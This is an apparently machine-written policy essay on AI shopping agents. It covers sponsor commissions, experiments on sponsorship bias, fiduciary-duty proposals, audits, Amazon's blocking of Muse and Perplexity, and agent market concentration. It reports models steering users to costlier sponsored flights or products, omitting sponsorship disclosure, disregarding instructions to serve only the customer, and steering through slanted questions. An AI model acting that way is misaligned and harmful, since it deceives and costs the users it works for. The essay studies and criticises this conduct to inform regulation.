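Suppose two shops sell equally good headphones that cost $80 to supply. One charges $100 and pays the agent's maker nothing. The other charges $110 and pays a 5% commission:

| | $100 pair | $110 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ana pays | $100 | $110 |
| Agent's maker receives | $0 | $5.50 |
| Seller keeps | $20 | $24.50 |

The maker earns $5.50 more if Ana buys the pair that costs her an extra $10. It also risks losing her as a customer. If her future business is worth V to the maker, and d is the chance that this order drives her away, steering her to the expensive pair pays when

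$5.50 > d × V

Suppose the agent's maker earns $5.50 more from sellers by steering Ana away from the $100 pair, but loses a customer worth $300 if she finds out and leaves. Steering her is profitable if the chance of losing her is below about 1.8%. If Ana approves each order, and one time in 30 she looks up the price elsewhere and leaves, the maker's expected loss is $10, so it should recommend the $100 pair. If nobody looks at the order before payment and the chance falls to one in 200, the expected loss is only $1.50, and steering her earns the maker $4 after that loss.

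The form of the fee matters more than its size. If both sellers paid 5%, the maker would earn only 50 cents more from the expensive pair, and with a flat $5 per order it would earn nothing extra. A plan like Meta's could therefore be fairly harmless if every shop pays the same rate. It would be more worrying if Muse also buys from shops that pay no fee, because Meta would then have a reason to steer it away from them.

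### What models do when told about a sponsor

Agents tend to choose a product less often when its seller advertises it. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced sales in ACES, and in an exploratory test by Wang it cut the promoted tool's share of picks by 26–34 percentage points in four of five models. Models behave quite differently when the company deploying them asks them to favor a sponsor.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a booking company's assistant. The company's instructions suggested, but did not require, that the assistant prioritize certain airlines that paid commission. When a customer asked for a flight, the assistant could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

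Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the expensive one in about 21% of trials.

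In a further test, the researchers told the models that the commission was 1%, 10% or 20%. The models adjusted to the commission less consistently than to the customer's finances, though some already recommended the sponsor so often that they had little room to go higher. The models didn't seem to be calculating what the company would earn. If so, a maker that mentions a sponsor to its agent could cause it to steer customers heavily toward that sponsor, even for a very small commission.

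Wu and colleagues told models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally, and most models shifted in the expected direction. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight over 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer, while Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking recommended it much less whatever the instruction. According to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026) also varied the party to whom a shopping agent is delegated. Wadi and Ma conclude in their subtitle that role assignment "induces sponsorship bias".

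View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that Wu and colleagues only showed that models follow instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. The objection about price is weak. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so a preference for better airlines can't explain the average result. The objection about instructions is largely right, because the experiment shows what happens if a company asks a model to favor sponsors, but not whether any company does. However, it also shows how little instruction is needed, and that some models kept favoring the sponsor after being directly told not to.

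### Would Ana notice?

Approval protects Ana less when the agent that made the choice also describes the alternatives. When a customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored flight in 81–94% of trials. The models in this test made no false statements about the flights. But when they brought up the sponsored option, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the flight's price 21% of the time.

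*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this on 2,012 people, by Li's account. Participants chose an e-book from a selection in which the researchers had randomly made a fifth of the books sponsored. With ordinary search placement, people picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time. When a chatbot actively promoted those books, the figure was 61.2%, and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the effect. The paper reports that the chatbots mostly praised sponsored books and added caveats to the others, and rarely made things up. Without an instruction to persuade, they described both kinds of book alike.

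It is less clear that this hurt anyone. The participants could keep the book or take $1, and Li notes that those a chatbot persuaded weren't significantly less likely to keep it. Perhaps many of the books were about equally good. Paying an extra $10 for the same headphones is a more definite loss.

A maker could also steer Ana through the questions its agent asks, without tampering with the final ranking. Suppose one pair of headphones has better sound, another is more comfortable, and their batteries last equally long. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more to her. She truthfully answers comfort, so an honest ranking puts the comfortable pair first, even if she cares most about sound.

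Li used simulated buyers to test whether a shopping agent can steer a purchase through the question it asks. One run of GPT-6 Sol wrote the question, and a separate run, which wasn't told who the sponsor was, made the choice. Telling the first run that the platform would benefit from one product changed none of the 40 choices. Telling it to leave the rival's main strength out of the question raised the sponsored product's share from 40% to 70%, and left buyers worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A judge model rated 20 of these recommendations, all as consistent with the buyer's answer.

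### Expensive choices that nobody paid for

An agent can also work against its user when no seller has paid anything. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran about 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or PhD programs to 32 invented users. Each user sent a similar request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agent could look at the user's profile or emails before recommending five of 200 options. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. For three of them, the average price differed between rich and poor users as follows:

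| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when the user asks for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation", which is too strong a name for the results in the first two columns. A wealthy traveler may well want the nonstop flight, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether users would be worse off. The last column shows a clear failure. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users.

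A 5% commission would be worth $10.40 more on the $336 flight. A maker that takes a percentage therefore has less reason to find and fix this kind of fault, even if it never asks its model to favor anyone. An outsider would have trouble telling such neglect from an honest mistake.

Users can narrow the gap themselves. A numerical price limit nearly closed it for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a cap in a standing authorization may work better than asking for something cheap. Hiding financial information also reduced the flight gaps to $17 or less. Hiding other details, such as the user's job, mostly didn't help and sometimes widened the gap.

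All of these results come from experiments. Nobody seems to have published evidence that Muse, ChatGPT, or Google's or Amazon's agents choose products because a seller pays. OpenAI's old rule about Instant Checkout is the closest thing to such evidence, but it was a stated policy for breaking ties, and OpenAI could plausibly have adopted it for shoppers' convenience.

### What commissions did to human advice

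Human intermediaries are better evidence of what happens when the payments are real. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents mostly recommended products that paid them high commissions, even when a cheaper alternative was clearly better for the customer. When a new rule made agents disclose their commission on one product, they recommended products the rule didn't cover.

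Even an intermediary whose fee rises with the client's gain may not try hard enough. Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that real estate agents sold their own homes for about 3.7% more than clients' comparable homes, and waited about nine and a half days longer to sell. A real estate agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns $150 by getting a client another $10,000, which may not be worth another week of work. A shopping agent's maker might also pay for the computing to check a tenth shop but receive none of the savings.

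One line in a maker's instructions can bias the advice an AI agent gives to millions of people, more than any human broker could mislead. But researchers can test for such bias by giving the model the same request a thousand times and changing only the sponsor, which they can't do with a broker.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and many financial advisers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for holding AI agents to the same standard. Companies might object that they can't guarantee loyalty from models they don't fully understand, but the paper argues that this would be a reason not to deploy them. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* describes a report in which Sally Hubbard argues that either agents must work for their users or users must understand when an agent is working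 for a corporation.

The Capitol Forum's reply goes further than it needs to. No maker can promise that its agent will always find the best headphones, and a law that required this would remove useful agents along with disloyal ones. But a maker can know which sellers pay it, what it tells the model about them, and whether it tested for favoritism, even without understanding the model's inner workings. A narrower duty could cover those things and leave honest mistakes to ordinary negligence rules.

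There is some evidence that such duties change behavior. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied a US proposal to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by about half, although a court later struck the rule down.

If a duty of loyalty ruled out commissions that differ between sellers, makers would lose income and would have to charge all sellers alike or charge their users. In a model by Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), the seller with the lowest costs can afford to pay advisers the most, so commissions can direct customers to the most efficient seller. Equal fees would remove that effect, but it would help a shopper only if the efficient seller also charged less.

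### Labels, audits and subscriptions

In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose "algorithmic nutrition labels" for shopping agents. A label would show which sources an agent consults, whether it favors affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. Outside auditors would verify the labels. Bartholomew and Becher also want users to be able to move their preferences and purchase history to a rival agent, and to switch off automation for purchases such as gifts. Because the technology changes quickly, they want any such law to expire unless legislators renew it.

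Labels cost little, but the e-book experiment suggests they don't do much to counter persuasion, and nobody reads a label before a delegated purchase. A receipt could be more useful. If it showed that the maker had earned $5.50 and that an equivalent pair was available for $100, Ana would know to change agents. If she could also move her data easily, she would be more likely to leave, which raises d in the formula above. But the maker would have a reason to define "equivalent" narrowly, so someone else would have to check the comparison.

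US law already forbids some hidden payments. In 2020 the FTC took action against LendEDU, a website that presented its rankings of financial products as objective while selling places in them. An agent that claims to find the best offer but secretly ranks offers by commission would seem to be doing the same thing.

Audits look like good value. Detecting a rise in a seller's share of picks from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 requests with the payment and 1,600 without. At 10 cents per request, the test costs $320. Outsiders can't run this test themselves because they can't switch Meta's fees on and off. A regulator could require makers to run it, or researchers could record what Muse chooses before a fee takes effect and repeat the same requests afterwards. An auditor would also need to see whole conversations, because Li's one-sided questions left a final recommendation that looked fine on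 its own.

Paying for the agent directly would remove much of the conflict. In the headphone example, steering costs Ana $10 and earns the maker $5.50, so both would be better off if she paid the maker $7 to have the agent choose the cheaper pair. Whether a $20 monthly subscription would save her money overall depends on how much she spends through the agent. If steering adds 10% to her prices, it costs her about $17 a month on groceries of $40 a week, slightly less than the subscription. For someone who spends $500 a month, it costs $50.

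People who spend little, many of whom are poor, would therefore tend to keep the free agent. A maker could also charge a subscription and still collect commissions, so subscribers would need a contract or law that forbids those commissions.

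## Will agent buying concentrate markets or open them?

A user who thinks her agent favors sellers that pay its maker can switch to another agent if a good one exists and her usual shops let it buy from them. So the effect of agents on competition has to be assessed separately for sellers of goods, the platforms where they sell, and the makers of agents, because one of these markets can become more competitive while another becomes more concentrated.

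Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under the merger guidelines that US authorities adopted in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

### Ten coffee roasters

A small coffee roaster has to spend heavily to get people to notice it, but an agent that reads a hundred product pages may find it anyway. Easier search has helped obscure products before. *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester, 2011) compared the catalog and online sales of a clothing retailer that offered the same items at the same prices in both. Online sales were less concentrated on the most popular items. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to also give producers clearer signals of what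 buyers want and make customized goods easier to find.

Agent buying could instead concentrate markets, because similar models make similar choices. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch for 45% of its purchases. Agents also respond strongly to ratings, which a new roaster doesn't have yet. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found a related effect in a field experiment at a large online retailer. Recommendations based on other customers' purchases could lead individuals to try new products, but total sales became more concentrated because similar customers discovered the same products.

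Suppose two well-known roasters each have 30% of the market and eight small ones each have 5%. Some buyers then get agents, which either spread their orders evenly or give one favorite 45% and split the rest equally:

| Who buys, and how | HHI |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses an agent | 2,000 |
| Half use agents that spread orders evenly | 1,250 |
| Half use agents that favor one small roaster | 1,490 |
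| Half use agents that favor one well-known roaster | 1,980 |
| Everyone uses agents that favor the same roaster | 2,360 |

Even if AI agents all buy from the same seller, they can make a market less concentrated, as long as people tend to buy from a different one. Agents concentrate the market most when nearly everyone uses them. The effect also depends on which seller they favor. They may favor famous brands, because models learn about products partly from the web, where those brands come up more often.

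The index doesn't measure how quickly agents' preferred seller can change. A small roaster might buy equipment to serve 45% of agents' orders, then lose most of those orders when the model's developer releases an update. This should happen less when agents know their users' tastes, because Ana's orders for dark roast and Ben's for decaf would go to different companies.

### Agents from the shop and agents from outside

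Shahidi and colleagues divide agents by who supplies them. A "bring-your-own" agent carries its user's instructions and data from one site to another. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes with the platform, as rented shoes come with a bowling alley. (Andrey Fradkin, one of the five authors, works for Amazon.) Their other distinction is between generalists and specialists, which gives four types:

| | Generalist | Specialist |
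|---|---|---|
| User brings it | Shops anywhere and remembers preferences, but sites may slow or block it | Knows one field, such as travel, and compares rival sites within it |
| Platform provides it | Comes with a phone or app, and may steer users to its owner's services | Works best on its own platform, with the greatest risk of steering and lock-in |

An outside agent is more likely to find Ana the $6.50 bag of coffee at another shop. The platform's agent has better data about the platform's products and takes no effort to set up, but it may never check other shops. It could also recommend the platform's own goods over better ones from independent sellers, a practice known as self-preferencing.

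The platform also has to choose between relying on outside agents and running its own. Outside agents save it the cost of running a model and reduce its liability, but it learns less about its customers and has fewer chances to steer them. Amazon has invested in its own agent. In May 2026 it put Alexa for Shopping into its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Customers had to click an icon to use its predecessor, Rufus.

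### Why Amazon keeps agents out

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, 2026, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the agent's shopping options. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports several complaints from Amazon:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would visit the store, and Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent while browsing.
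- Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that these go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.
- Muse collects data from customers' accounts.
- Agents bypass Amazon's personalized pages and show people products that don't fit their shopping history.

Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that should be free to refuse a food delivery app. California law supports the comparison by requiring delivery apps to get a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. But the analogy suits a small shop better than a company with roughly 40% of US online sales and its own shopping agent.

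Amazon itself does something close to what it objects to, since its Buy for Me tool purchases goods from other companies' websites. Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, discovered around Christmas 2025 that Amazon had copied her listings and was placing orders for its customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026). She could identify the orders by their email addresses, which ended in "buyforme.amazon".

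Perplexity, a startup whose agent Amazon has also tried to keep out, gave reporters a simpler explanation, that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Fortune (2025) put Amazon's expected advertising revenue for that year at almost $70 billion.

A small calculation shows why this motive is stronger for Amazon than for most shops. Suppose a $100 order earns a shop $12 in commission and $8 in advertising, and agents ignore the ads. Let k be the share of agents' orders that the shop would receive even if it blocked agents, because their users would come and buy in person. For each order that an agent places, admitting agents brings in $12 with probability 1 − k and loses $8 with probability k. It therefore pays when

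12 × (1 − k) > 8 × k, so k < 60%

A shop with loyal customers and a k of 70% loses $2 per agent order by admitting agents, while a lesser-known shop with a k of 20% gains $8. Amazon probably has a high k, since PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's website. The calculation overstates the loss if sponsored listings keep influencing agents, as they would have in ACES.

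If enough people come to rely on Muse, some will buy from other shops when Muse can't reach Amazon, and k will fall. Amazon has signaled that it may work with outside agents later, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. So far it has mostly tightened its rules. In November 2025 it blocked the tool that ChatGPT uses to read live pages, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). It also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

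### What other retailers allow

EBay's terms, quoted in PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*, prohibit automated tools that lack its permission, including "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". That covers almost any purchase an agent makes without asking for approval. EBay is testing its own shopping agent but is more willing than Amazon to work with partners, according to EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*.

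Other retailers give agents limited access. PYMNTS reports that Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout, while the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Walmart sells inside Google's Gemini, but its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket once a shopper picks a Walmart item. Walmart therefore gets the sale and keeps much of the customer relationship. This arrangement with Google doesn't mean that any agent can shop at Walmart.

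Retailers that join an AI company's checkout may also have to pay for it. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, warned that they could end up paying the AI company a fee for sales they would have made on their own sites.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate the assistant transparently. Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge issued a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from the store, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

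On appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The court decided the case on the narrower question of who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon said that Perplexity was therefore directing the visit. Perplexity replied that only the user's computer connects to Amazon.

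On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against Perplexity in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The judges reasoned that the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is her tool. The hacking law Amazon invoked is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favor, and Amazon's reading might have made ordinary customers accomplices to a crime. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon relied partly on the risk that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the judges considered too abstract a threat to Amazon's reputation.

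The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them. It doesn't require Amazon to serve agents or stop it from blocking them by technical means. It also leaves open whether a company that controls its assistant more closely could be liable. An agent that runs on its maker's servers and connects to Amazon from there might well be such a case. The judges said Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Ana, so Amazon could threaten to close her account, which would probably deter her more than a lawsuit against Perplexity.

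Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. According to Constantin, Amazon relies on contract law in the complaint and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No court seems to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

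### How concentrated the makers of agents are

The best public figures on agent makers come from Forter. Adding together OpenAI's two products gives these shares of agent orders:

| Company | September 1 to November 29, 2026 | November 23–29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Muse) | 47% | 53% |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent) | 28% | 20% |
| xAI (Grok) | 15% | 19% |
| Instinct | 8% | 6% |
| Google | 2% | 2% |
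| HHI | 3,286 | 3,610 |

Both scores are about twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. But the market was even more concentrated before Muse. In the week of September 7, two weeks before Forter first detected Muse, 85% of agent orders went through commerce protocols, which only ChatGPT and Google use among the agents listed. If Google had its current 2%, OpenAI had about 83%, and the index was

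83² + 2² + up to 15² for everyone else ≈ 7,000

Even if Google had 10%, the index would have been above 5,700. Meta's arrival therefore reduced concentration considerably, although Meta itself now has more than half of the orders.

The market doesn't look closed, since its leader changed within three months, but it is far too young for these shares to predict much. The figures come from one company's customers and leave out purchases that Amazon's own agent makes on Amazon. The security firm HUMAN puts Muse's share higher, at 72%, but it counts requests to websites. Muse clicks through a shop's pages as a person would, so it probably makes many more requests per order than ChatGPT does through a protocol.

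Shahidi and colleagues see the underlying AI models as one possible source of lasting concentration. Training a model has a high fixed cost, while running an agent costs money mainly when someone uses it. If a good agent requires its own model, there can't be many more agent makers than model developers. Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Google all train their own models, and their agents together placed 94% of the orders in the last week of November. But these companies also had huge numbers of users before launching their agents, which may explain their lead just as well.

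Copying software costs almost nothing, so agents should stay cheap unless better results require much more computing. The chapter suggests that the business could come to resemble search or social media, with free agents funded by advertising. Both markets are highly concentrated.

### What could keep Ana with one agent

Suppose Ana's agent knows her habits and makes a mistake in 2% of her grocery orders, while a new agent would make one in 10% of its first ten orders. If each mistake costs her $10, switching would cost an extra 8% × 10 × $10 = $8, plus $2 of her time to write a new standing authorization. A rival that saved her 50 cents a week would make up that $10 in 20 weeks. For clothes or travel, an agent has much more to learn about her, so the preferences her current agent has stored would give her a stronger reason to stay with it.

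Payment details tie a buyer less closely to one agent if she keeps them in a separate wallet that many agents can use, such as Stripe's Link, because she could then change agents without entering her cards again. A wallet that works only with its maker's agents would make switching harder.

Exclusive access could matter most, because a rival can't overcome it by building a better agent. If only Amazon's agent can buy on Amazon and that agent ignores other shops, Ana needs a second agent to find the price of coffee elsewhere, and has to compare the two prices herself. Exclusive deals between outside agents and large shops would have a similar effect. If such a deal moved 10 percentage points of orders from OpenAI to Meta, the index for late November would rise from 3,610 to 4,470.

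### What competition authorities have done

No competition authority seems to have decided whether a large shop must admit outside agents. Several have dealt with similar disputes:

- In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to shut out rival general-purpose AI assistants. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change that December, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. Meta was therefore excluding rivals from WhatsApp less than a year before Amazon excluded Muse.
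- In September 2025, the US judge in the Google search case barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app as well as for search. The aim was to stop Google from extending its search monopoly to AI assistants.
- The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows it to set rules for the company. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant.
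- The FTC's 2023 antitrust suit accuses Amazon of punishing sellers that offer lower prices elsewhere, which Amazon denies. If the FTC is right, even an agent with access to every shop would find fewer bargains, because sellers would be afraid to offer them.

European law gives an excluded agent maker more grounds for a legal challenge. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, from ranking their own products more favorably than other sellers'. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on Google's refusal to make another company's car-charging app work with Android Auto. It held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing such access if it designed its platform for other companies to use.

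Amazon could answer that it built its store for shoppers and sellers, not for rival agents. Its position is stronger still in the US, where courts have rarely required even a monopolist to deal with its competitors since *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

### Open protocols and portable data

With ten agents and 1,000 shops, connecting every agent to every shop separately takes 10,000 integrations. If everyone adopts one open protocol, it takes 1,010. That mainly helps small agent makers, which can't negotiate with 1,000 shops.

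Permission has been a bigger obstacle than technology, though. Muse needs no integration because it uses the shop's ordinary pages. As it spread, the share of agent orders on Forter's network that went through a protocol fell from 85% to 20% in eleven weeks. Total agent orders grew about 16-fold over roughly the same period, so orders through protocols probably still rose nearly fourfold. A shop can still block an agent, whether or not the agent supports the shop's protocol.

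Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and a standard called Web Bot Auth address Amazon's complaint about transparency by letting an agent prove its identity with every request. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. The Ninth Circuit noted that Perplexity's assistant lacked an identifying label that would have let Amazon block it. Agent makers therefore have little reason to identify their agents unless sites grant them access in return.

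A rule could require a dominant shop that runs its own buying agent to admit outside agents that identify themselves and meet the same security standards. Smaller shops could stay exempt, since buyers can easily go elsewhere. The dominant shop might charge a fee for lost advertising ($8 per $100 order in the earlier example), but a regulator would need to check it. After a US court ordered Apple in 2021 to let apps link to outside payment pages, Apple charged a commission of up to 27% on those sales, which removed most of the reason to use the links. A judge ruled in 2025 that Apple had violated the order.

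Portable data helps with a different problem, the mistakes a new agent makes before it knows its customer's habits. The Digital Markets Act already lets customers of the largest platforms authorize another company to receive the data their activity generates, continuously and free of charge. If Ana lived in the EU, she could have Amazon send her order history to a new agent, which would avoid much of the $8 in early mistakes. Her old agent's inferences about her taste are harder to transfer, because they may exist only in notes written for one particular model.

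An order history also shows what she has been willing to pay, so she would want to be careful about who receives it. Portability helps whichever company people switch to. If that company is Meta, easier transfers would bring more users and data to the maker whose agents already place over half of the orders.
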